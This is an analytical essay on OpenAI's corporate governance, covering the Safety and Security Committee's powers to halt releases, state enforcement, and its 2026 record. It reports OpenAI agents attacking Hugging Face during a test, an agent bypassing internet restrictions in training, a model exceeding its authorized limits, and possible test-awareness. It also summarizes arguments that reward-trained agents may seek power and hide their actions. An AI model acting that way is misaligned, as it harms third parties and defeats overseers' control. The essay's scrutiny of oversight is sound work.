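A committee of one corporation cannot automatically give orders to another corporation's managers. This mattered less while the nonprofit managed the whole business. After the recapitalization, the committee needed a legal basis for its authority over the PBC, which paragraph 9 provides through two documents.

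The nonprofit's board adopted a Unanimous Written Consent on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee. The consent gave the committee authority over "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, and the committee keeps those powers. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must also give the committee "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", over the PBC's safety and security actions.

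OpenAI has not published either document. Not For Private Gain asked for the consent in November 2025 and was still asking in September 2026, when it also found that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it was still in force (Not For Private Gain, 2026). California should have a copy of the contract, since OpenAI promised to provide it and any material amendment promptly. Parts of the contract may describe security procedures that OpenAI has good reason to keep secret, but the company could still publish the list of actions that need approval.

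Without the contract's text, it is hard to know whether a release must wait for the committee's agreement. "Effective" could mean that the right must work in practice, or that the arrangement only resembles an approval right. "Current practice" is also unclear, because in September 2024 OpenAI described only a power to delay releases. If the committee was already signing off on each major release, the contract made that sign-off mandatory. If it could only step in when it had concerns, the contract may have preserved only that power, and a release the committee never examined would go ahead.

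Outside readers have interpreted the terms differently. Not For Private Gain wrote that the nonprofit would have "approval rights over safety and security decisions". Claims Journal (2026) described authority that "could potentially include" halting a release. The plain meaning of "approval right" favours the first reading, but the reference to earlier practice leaves OpenAI room to argue for a weaker one.

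The contract may also extend the committee's authority to models still in development, because the consent covers development as well as deployment. If the contract matches the consent, the committee might be able to refuse permission for a dangerous training run or a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

If the PBC ignored the contract, the Foundation, as the other signatory, would be the natural plaintiff. Its board would have to authorize the lawsuit, and nine of the board's 11 members are also directors of the PBC. An attorney general could press the board to sue, or accuse its members of failing in their duty to the charity, but either would be a slower way to stop a release than a committee vote.

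### What the committee's chair can see

Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's. The chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. The chair also receives everything regularly shared with the PBC's directors and any additional information they get about AI safety and security.

The chair's right to attend the PBC directors' meetings is more dependable than the committee's right under version 2 to require reports from Leadership, because the committee's members have to know which reports to require. But attending gives the chair only the information that the directors receive. If managers have not told the directors that a test went wrong, the chair will not learn of it at their meetings. The memorandum does not list any safety information that managers must report to the directors.

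Paragraph 13 requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and model access it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The PBC cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent. The committee could therefore ask for its own engineers and enough access to check the company's tests.

It is unclear whether anyone has used this right for oversight. OpenAI has not published the support agreement. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The right is also of limited use to the committee if its members disagree with the rest of the Foundation's board, because the full board makes the final decision about what the Foundation needs.

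### The power to halt a release

Under paragraph 11, the clearest of the safety terms, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to order "mitigation measures" for a model, including stopping its release. This power explicitly applies even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release.

Version 2 of the framework requires certain safeguards only when a model reaches High. If a model scored just below High for biological weapons, on tests that two committee members considered too easy, OpenAI could release it without those safeguards and still comply with its framework. Under paragraph 11, the committee could still demand the safeguards or hold the model back, without having to prove that the staff had broken a rule or got the rating wrong.

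Paragraph 11 also settles much of the uncertainty from September 2024, when OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee releases "along with the full board". The paragraph gives the authority to the committee and mentions no vote by other directors. Under an ordinary majority rule, three committee members could halt a release, whether the committee still has four members or has grown to five with Christiano.

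Paragraph 11 does not mention halting training or internal use. The committee could try to require a pause as a "mitigation measure", or rely on the contract's coverage of development. OpenAI could reply that the wording allows nothing stronger than halting a release. The memorandum addresses a possible dispute about risk thresholds and could easily have addressed this one too.

Version 2, which OpenAI had not updated by September 2026, lets "the Board" reverse Leadership's decisions. OpenAI wrote it when only one board existed, so the term could now mean either the Foundation's board, where six of the 11 directors would make a majority, or the PBC's, where five of the nine would. Altman can vote on both boards. Kolter and Christiano, who have the most technical knowledge of AI safety, can vote only on the Foundation's.

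| Question | Version 2, April 2025 | The 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | "The Board", which could now be either of two | The committee |
| Can they stop a model that is within the thresholds? | Not stated | Yes |
| Does a release wait for them? | No | Perhaps, depending on the unpublished contract |
| What must the PBC's directors consider? | Not stated | Only the mission, on safety and security |
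| What does the committee see? | Processes, and the reports it requires | For the chair, also the PBC's board meetings and papers |
| Who can change the terms? | Leadership, on the SAG's recommendation | OpenAI and California together, though a change to the committee's authority needs only notice |

### How the states could enforce the terms

The memorandum is between California's attorney general and OpenAI, Inc., the Foundation's legal name. The PBC did not sign separately. So if the PBC broke a safety term, California's contractual claim would most clearly be against the Foundation, for failing to make its subsidiary comply. Under paragraph 24, the case would go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

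Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, could also sue. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and her department said OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". She told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to Not For Private Gain. Her department's summary does not name a court for disputes, but Delaware usually hears such cases in its Court of Chancery, which specializes in corporate law.

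The memorandum sets no fine or other fixed consequence for a breach. A judge could order OpenAI to comply, for instance by giving the committee a contract it had withheld. California agreed not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, and it reserved all its rights. If OpenAI had misled the state, the attorney general could try to reopen the whole transaction. That threat is severe but hard to carry out, because investors have since put in money on the new terms and a court would hesitate to undo them. A smaller penalty would be a more credible threat for an ordinary breach, such as failing to consult the committee about one release.

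OpenAI owes California different kinds of warning for different changes.

| Proposed change | What OpenAI owes the attorney general |
|---|---|
| A change of control, a new PBC mission or materially weaker Class N rights | At least 21 days' written notice, with all material facts |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | The same 21 days |
| A material change to the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no minimum period |
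| A material amendment to the approval contract | A copy, promptly |
| New committee members | Nothing specified |

Under paragraph 11, the Foundation could arguably cut the committee's powers a day after writing to the attorney general. By comparison, it must give three weeks' notice before it agrees to move an office out of the state. California is entitled only to notice of either change, so if it objected, it would have to persuade OpenAI or a judge.

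The board could also weaken the committee without changing its authority, by replacing members who had halted a release. California's only condition on membership is that the chair may not be a PBC director. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might cover replacing those members, though the phrase is vague.

Regular meetings give the states another way to find out about problems. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with California's attorney general quarterly, and members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI made no such promise about the SSC. An attorney general who wanted to know whether the company had ignored the SSC would have to ask for a separate meeting with Kolter, its chair.

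Members of the public probably cannot enforce any of this. They are not parties to the memorandum, and enforcing a charity's duties is mainly the state's job. Delaware's statute does not help them either, since the PBC's directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Stockholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance competing interests, but while the company is private they need at least 2 percent of the shares, worth about $10 billion at the closing. If OpenAI lists its shares, they would need only $2 million worth. Even then, most people who own that much stock bought it to make money, so they are unlikely to sue for a slower release.

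Elon Musk took a case about OpenAI's structure to trial and lost in 2026. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that the judge had indicated before the trial that she could block the restructuring if Musk had standing, meaning the legal right to sue over it. No known ruling in the case has changed the committee's powers or the mission-only rule. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not amended the PBC's charter since the recapitalization.

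California's lawsuit of November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack reportedly rests on unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that don't require a company to have signed a memorandum. The attorney general may have thought those claims easier to prove. No court is known to have interpreted the safety terms, so the meaning of "effective approval right" remains untested.

### The deadline for a second Foundation-only director

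OpenAI promised to reduce the overlap between its boards slightly by 28 October 2026. The two states worded the promise differently:

- California requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- Delaware requires the nonprofit to have at least two directors, including the chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board.

Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version of the requirement, because he and Kolter make two directors who are not on the PBC's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano would only observe that board, and it linked his appointment to the commitments OpenAI had made in the states' reviews.

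California's version is harder to satisfy if "current" means a director who was in office when the parties signed in October 2025. Christiano was not in office then, so a director who was would have to leave the PBC's board. OpenAI seemed to understand the promise that way, since it said a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board. But "current" could also mean anyone in office at the deadline. It is unclear whether an original director has left the PBC's board or California has accepted Christiano instead.

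California would have little reason to dispute the word. The promise was meant to put more people on the Foundation's board who have no obligations to the PBC, and appointing an outside AI safety researcher would do this at least as well as having a long-serving director give up their PBC seat. But either option would reduce the overlap between the boards only slightly. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors would still be on both boards, or eight if one of them stepped down from the PBC's.

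### The argument over the settlement

The attorneys general compare the result with OpenAI's December 2024 proposal, under which the PBC would have run the whole business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. It kept its power over the board and its safety committee after what the Delaware Department of Justice called "a long and intensive negotiation", in which independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis advised Delaware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, predicted that "safety will be prioritized", Claims Journal reported.

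OpenAI defends the recapitalization mainly as a way to fund its mission. Taylor argues that the Foundation now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and the Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) blamed opposition on powerful detractors, many of whom stood to profit if the company faltered. That is a fair point about Musk, who owns a competitor, but it doesn't answer the charities and former employees who opposed the plan without any such interest. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) argued more moderately that the deal keeps a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete.

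People disagree about whether OpenAI needed that flexibility. According to Obsolete, OpenAI told California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. The economist Luigi Zingales replied that a cap of 100 times an investor's money hardly limits fundraising, so the real purpose must have been to free the company from its mission. His argument is stronger against the original plan than the final one, which removed the caps but kept safety decisions subject to the mission.

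Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had urged both states to reject the deal. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit in control only formally. If that is right, the states preserved a power that had already failed, though it failed when used to dismiss a chief executive, a much bigger step than halting one release.

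Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, thought the deal was a relative win on governance but an enormous financial loss. He also questioned how many PBC directors are independent. California requires a majority to be independent, but apart from excluding employees and managers, it lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. Lovely noted that Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi run businesses that are OpenAI customers or could benefit from its commercial activity. Not For Private Gain raised the same concern about Vélez and Vince, whose companies are significant customers. Together with Altman, these five make up six of the nine directors. Customer ties weaken the claim that the board is independent, although a customer can still be a careful director, and a bank that depends on OpenAI's models may want them to be safe.

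Not For Private Gain called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", but accepted that it was much better than OpenAI's first proposal. Its main concern was divided loyalty. If the directors on both boards put the PBC's interests first, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless", and would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

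The mission-only rule addresses part of this conflict well. When a director on both boards decides a safety question, both roles impose the same duty, because neither allows her to consider the stockholders' profits. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee whom Lovely quoted, also thought the overlap was less serious because the states can enforce the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission. The conflict remains when directors decide whether something is a safety question, and in every decision that clearly is not one.

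Money could also influence the Foundation. Besides its 26 percent stake, it holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares in 15 years if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold. That means growing from a valuation of about $500 billion at the closing to over $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will make the committee favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. A few months' delay to one model would probably make little difference over 15 years, but a long halt to OpenAI's best model might matter. The Foundation's directors could then tell themselves that the lost billions would have served humanity.

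Even Not For Private Gain, a critic of the recapitalization, said it might lead to more state oversight in practice than the old structure did, though over a narrower set of decisions. Before the recapitalization, an attorney general would have had to argue that directors had broken a general duty to the charity. Now the state can ask whether OpenAI kept a written promise, such as giving the committee the power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain urged the states to require the committee to record its decisions in writing as it made them, so that the states could check whether its members had considered only the mission.

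## What the committee is known to have done with its powers

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has had some power over OpenAI's releases since September 2024. The clearest public examples of its work are a review of the o1 model that month and its oversight of an investigation in July 2026. OpenAI announced both without saying what the committee had concluded or changed. For most other major safety decisions of 2026, OpenAI has said only that "we" made them.

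### The review of o1

OpenAI disclosed the o1 review in the September 2024 post that announced the independent committee. According to the post, the SSC examined the results of o1's safety evaluations and the criteria the company had used to judge whether the model was fit to launch. Reviewing the criteria was useful because a model can pass every test if the company sets the passing standard too low.

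OpenAI did not say when the review took place or whether the launch had waited for it. It had already released an early version, o1-preview, by the time it published the post. If the committee did its review after that release, it was too late to ask for changes beforehand, and its members could only have recommended improvements or a withdrawal.

The earlier committee, which included Altman and senior staff, almost certainly did most or all of the review. The board gave the independent committee, made up of four outside directors, its authority on 15 September, one day before the post, and OpenAI wrote that the committee "will become" independent. The review is therefore poor evidence of how the outside directors behave when they disagree with Altman.

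### What Kolter has said

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, spoke to the Associated Press a few days after the recapitalization. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that the committee could halt the release of systems it found unsafe. Kolter described this power more mildly, saying the committee could "do things like request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

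Kolter spoke of a request, but California's memorandum gives the committee the power to order a halt. He may have been speaking informally. He also said that the agreements with the two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had. That matters because the memorandum promises the committee an approval right "consistent with current practice". If the committee had been approving every major release, Kolter, as its chair, could naturally have said so then, but he described a power to step in. His remark is only slight evidence, because it is one sentence in an interview and nobody outside has read the contract.

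Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders can infer almost nothing from his refusal, since if he declines such questions as a matter of policy, he would have given the same answer whether or not the committee had intervened.

He was more forthcoming about the subjects the committee considers, which include AI agents that might leak data after reading malicious text, the theft of model weights, help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. The list goes well beyond the catastrophic risks in the Preparedness Framework and is a lot for four part-time directors to follow. At the time, OpenAI was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit from parents whose teenage son had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. It is unclear whether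 the committee has ever asked for a change to the chatbot's behaviour.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He said the commitments could be a very big deal or could remain words on paper, and that nobody yet knew which. Hiring is a useful test because outsiders can check it more easily than private discussions. Not For Private Gain had still found no sign of such staff by September 2026.

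### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it was conducting a review with external advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". A spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) and promised a technical report. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the attack at a media event, saying the investigation was still under way.

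This is the best evidence that the committee was involved in any of the events of 2026. But "oversight" could mean that its members chose the advisers, set the questions and read the evidence, or only that they received a briefing at the end. OpenAI said that "we" were conducting the review, so management ran the daily work.

By 29 July, OpenAI was also working with the security company CrowdStrike to establish what its models had done on its own network and on other companies' systems. METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. This outside work gives the public some independent evidence about the attack but much less about the directors, because neither assignment, as OpenAI described it, covered how the board had supervised the company.

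The committee was already responsible for overseeing the safety of OpenAI's model development, and the attack began in a test during development. A thorough review would have covered what the members knew beforehand and whether they should have asked for more information. It is hard for a committee to oversee an inquiry into its own performance, so someone outside it should have handled that part.

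The members may well have known very little. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody had been monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what it could do. The model was unreleased, and the committee's regular reports covered technical assessments and monitoring after release, so they would not necessarily have included a gap in monitoring during tests. Two employees had warned executives about that gap months earlier, but it is unclear whether anyone passed the warning on to a director.

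### The first pauses and the Critical rating

OpenAI then made several decisions that restricted its own work. It explained them in three posts, on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, none of which mentions the board or the SSC.

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided for each workload whether it was safe to resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold for longer.

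A board committee could not sensibly have made all of these decisions, because disconnecting a model that might be attacking someone is too urgent to wait for four directors to meet. OpenAI's new monitoring rules also require a quick response. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

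The committee could have had a larger part in deciding when to restart. OpenAI had weeks to prepare and was choosing how much evidence of safety to require before it resumed training its most powerful models. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It did not disclose who had approved those requirements or who had confirmed that it met them.

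On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. It based this conclusion on evaluations that were only a few days old. At the same time, it announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

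Managers could have called Kolter that night, but the committee could hardly have studied the results in time to do more than react. Management or its staff therefore almost certainly made this decision. They were right not to wait, because they were adding precautions and the directors could have asked for more later.

**The rating and the release.** In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm for release. OpenAI began releasing the model that week but initially limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, briefed reporters on the rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

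The directors could have been closely involved this time, because they had more than three weeks after the first warning. They would also have had questions to ask about the evidence. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Only OpenAI's other safeguards could stop the remaining 8.5 percent. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. A director might have asked whether Astra was better behaved or had recognized the test.

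It is not publicly known whether a director asked. In the hypothetical Critical case OpenAI described in 2023, the board does not overrule the decision. The company's public account of the first real case does not mention the board.

The omission matters because OpenAI had never released a Critical model before, and the committee existed to check decisions like this one. The committee may have reviewed the decision thoroughly, but if it did, OpenAI missed an easy opportunity to reassure the public.

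### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused work again in September, saying it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The report traced the decision to an agent that got past restrictions on its internet access during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

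On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it did stay within those limits.

Of the decisions in 2026, the shelving looks most like one the committee might have ordered. It stopped a planned release over a safety problem, which California's memorandum allows the committee to do. But management had strong reasons of its own to hold the model back. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company two months earlier, and a similar accident involving a released model would have been far more damaging. The reported reason for the decision therefore doesn't help establish who made it.

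OpenAI did not hold back the whole GPT-6.1 family. By early November, OpenAI's *Safety*, an index of the company's safety posts, linked to a launch page for GPT-6.1 Sol and a system card addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. Someone had evidently decided that the problem was confined to one model or that the others had adequate safeguards. Either the committee or the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may have helped make that decision.

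The table separates what OpenAI has disclosed about the committee's part from what outsiders can check.

| Decision | The committee's disclosed part | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Release of o1, September 2024 | It reviewed the criteria and the test results | Only OpenAI's statement |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Oversight, which OpenAI did not define | METR's and Redwood's findings on the models' behaviour |
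| Training pauses, July and August | None in OpenAI's post about them | Only OpenAI's description of what it paused |
| Critical rating and restricted release of Astra, September | None in OpenAI's posts about them | The limits that users encounter, and later tests of the model |
| Second pause, September | Unclear | Little beyond OpenAI's statement |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unclear | That the model has not come out |

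### The rewrite of the framework

When OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025, it said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical and announced the rewrite on 18 August, but version 2 was still in force when it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

The expectation was not a promise, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before the release. But because of the delay, it wrote new requirements for a Critical model while it was developing one and preparing to sell it. Rules written in advance are easier to trust because nobody yet knows which product they will delay.

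OpenAI said that it needed to go beyond its current framework and would "evolve" it to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. This would fill a gap, since the Hugging Face attack happened before any release. OpenAI also said it intended to involve outside organizations. It set no deadline and did not say whether the board's role would change or whether the committee would have to approve the new version.

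The rewrite may still be unfinished. None of the nine posts at the top of OpenAI's safety index, dated from 7 October to 9 November, is a new Preparedness Framework. They include an updated Model Spec (which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave) and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI also published in November, mentions oversight by the SSC, but it is unclear whether the company considers it part of the rewrite.

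The new framework will be a good test of whether the committee has the right of approval that OpenAI promised it in 2024. OpenAI could easily settle the question by including a line that records the members' approval and its date.

The rewrite could also affect what OpenAI tells regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment. OpenAI has promised to publish material updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with reasons, within 30 days. If the rewrite changes the directors' role and OpenAI treats that as a material update, the public should get an explanation.

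### Paul Christiano's appointment

Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September 2026, eight days after the Critical rating. He had previously worked at OpenAI, where he contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested early versions of GPT-4. Until he joined, Kolter had been the only AI researcher among the committee's known members.

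According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano is a director of the Foundation and a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. Raj described his seats the same way in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, which is wrong, or at least imprecise, about the company. The Foundation made the appointment, so its account is the better source.

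Christiano joined because he thinks a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI could happen soon. He put the risk at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates not based on a precise model.

He argued, first, that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better AI researchers, and he thought this might bring more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years before. He cited OpenAI's prediction that this might be possible within 18 months, though his own forecast ranged from several months to several years. Second, he argued that companies train agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. He thought the incidents of 2026 had made this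 more than a theoretical worry.

Christiano did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Raj's headline presented this as a criticism of OpenAI alone, but Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular. Still, it is unusual for a new director to publish such a view on the day he joins, and doing so makes him harder to dismiss as a friend of management. He also wrote that developers should slow down when necessary, and the public can hold him to that.

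Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation said in a footnote that in that role he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Otherwise he might have tested models from OpenAI or its competitors for the government while overseeing OpenAI's models for the Foundation.

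The footnote covers his government job. The Foundation did not say whether he would also step aside from committee discussions about the government, such as how much access OpenAI should give official testers. A complete recusal would deprive the committee of his expertise where it would be most useful. A published rule would at least let people know which discussions he had missed.

Christiano was not on the committee when OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating. The second pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed within three weeks of his arrival, but that timing is weak evidence that he influenced either decision. OpenAI had already paused training twice that summer without him, and new incidents and test results could explain the later decisions.

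He wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and management took these issues. Few people who have dealt with the members have described their attitudes publicly, but he wrote this before he had worked with them for long. He also said the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does badly by that standard so far, because outsiders can verify almost nothing about its behaviour.

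In October, OpenAI's research leaders publicly answered the open letter from the three dismissed safety researchers, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the company was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. A reply from the committee would have carried more weight, because the research leaders were defending a dismissal that they or their colleagues had presumably approved.

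### Does the committee have the "final say"?

The 2025 settlement lets the SSC halt an OpenAI release, so a committee vote to do so should prevail even if Altman objects. Press reports that say the committee has the final say on releases are only partly right.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, Leadership makes the decision when the committee does not act, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The chief executive or his delegate therefore has the final say on an ordinary release, unless the unpublished approval contract requires otherwise.

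The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the committee even less of a role. OpenAI can release a model if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it records its reasons with advice from the SAG and, where appropriate, outside experts. Neither this process nor the procedure for safety incidents mentions the committee. For EU purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee these risks, so the responsible board could differ between Europe and California. These documents don't remove the committee's power to halt a release, but staff would not learn about that power from reading them.

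"A power to stop releases" would be a more accurate phrase than "final say".

### Why silence is weak evidence

The committee has never publicly halted a release. The obvious conclusion is that it is idle, and it may be.

But a committee that works well might never halt a release in public either. Suppose Kolter tells a manager that he will not accept a model without better protection against misuse, and the engineers add it before the release. The committee gets what it wanted without a vote, and outsiders see an ordinary launch. After a few such conversations, managers would start making the changes before he asked. Even a formal order might stay secret, because OpenAI could present the delay as its own decision.

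The absence of a publicly known halt is stronger evidence that the committee is idle if an active committee would be likely to produce one. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone thinks the committee is equally likely to be active or idle, and that an idle committee never halts anything. If an active committee has a 5 percent chance of a publicly known halt in two years, seeing none should raise the estimate that the committee is idle from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If the chance is 60 percent, seeing none should raise the estimate to about 71 percent. The lower chance seems more realistic because Kolter treats the proceedings as confidential.

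OpenAI's silence about the committee's role in the Astra release is somewhat more informative. The company mentioned the committee in July 2026, when it needed to reassure people about the Hugging Face investigation. It had at least as much reason to do so in September, when it released Astra, which it had just rated Critical. If the committee had formally approved that release, OpenAI would probably have wanted people to know. But its lawyers might have advised against saying so, or the writers might have used "we" to include the committee, so the silence is only a reason to doubt that the committee formally approved the release.

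The committee could provide better evidence by publishing, once a year, how many releases it reviewed before launch, how many times it asked for changes or a delay, and how often management refused. It could do this without revealing anything about a particular model or publishing its discussions. It has good reasons to keep some of those discussions private, since a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help an attacker, and managers may speak less openly if they expect to read their words in the press.

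## Whether a company board can credibly oversee frontier AI safety

Outsiders see too little of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to judge it by its results. People debating whether a company's board can oversee dangerous AI therefore argue mostly from the November 2023 crisis, other companies with a social mission, and the law on directors' duties.

### The former directors' case

When Tasha McCauley joined OpenAI's board in 2018 and Helen Toner in 2021, they were "cautiously optimistic" that its structure could be a model for other AI companies. By May 2024 they had given up that hope. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their argument has three premises:

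1. The pressure to make money from advanced AI is enormous, and it will sometimes conflict with the public good.
2. If any company could have resisted that pressure, it was OpenAI, because a charity controlled it and the board's job was to uphold the charity's mission.
3. OpenAI's structure failed anyway.

They concluded that governments must start building effective regulation now.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second describes OpenAI's legal design well but makes the board look better than it was. The board had as many insiders as outsiders and no technical staff. A better-prepared board with the same charter might have done better.

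The third premise is true, but profit may not have been the only cause. Employees had shares to sell and an offer from Microsoft, but they also never got an explanation from the directors. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the directors meant well but owed employees and others a clear and convincing explanation, according to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. If an explanation would have kept enough staff, the failure was partly avoidable.

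Still, Toner and McCauley claimed only that boards cannot reliably stand up to investors. A board that did so four times out of five would be good for most purposes but a poor safeguard against catastrophe, because a single failure could be enough to cause one.

### The reply from OpenAI's board

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers replied in the same magazine within days, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They relied mainly on the WilmerHale review, which they said had received "ample input" from Toner and McCauley and had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. They added that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

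Their last point is the only one about how well the new board could oversee him, and it is weak evidence. A commenter on *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* objected that a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal will be forthcoming with the new directors at first. Directors also can't notice what someone successfully keeps from them, as the old board found with the Startup Fund.

The argument about profit would remain even if Altman had told the old board everything, because the directors could still have faced a release that was dangerous and worth billions of dollars.

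A better argument for boards doesn't depend on Altman's character. Directors fail when they lack information, expertise or a clear mandate, and a company can give them all of these. OpenAI has moved in that direction by appointing two AI researchers to the SSC and accepting that the committee can halt a release. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* similarly argues that directors of companies in general need to apply their established duties to AI and don't need new ones. The article quotes Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, who coined "vibe governance" for boards that take comfort in having a policy, a framework and some training. She would ask them who is responsible for the outcome and what evidence there is that the controls work.

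Those are good questions for OpenAI's directors too. But the old board's worst problem in November 2023 was that it could not withstand the consequences of firing Sam Altman, and more expertise would not have solved that.

### How a company drifts from its mission

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the gradual loss of a company's social commitments "amoral drift". In their model the pressure comes from shareholders, even well-meaning ones. A bidder who plans to raise profits by polluting might offer a shareholder $500 more than her shares are worth now. She would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution if the choice were hers alone. But if her shares have a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth only 50 cents to her, so she sells. Managers who fear such a bid drop their social commitments before it comes, to make the company harder to buy.

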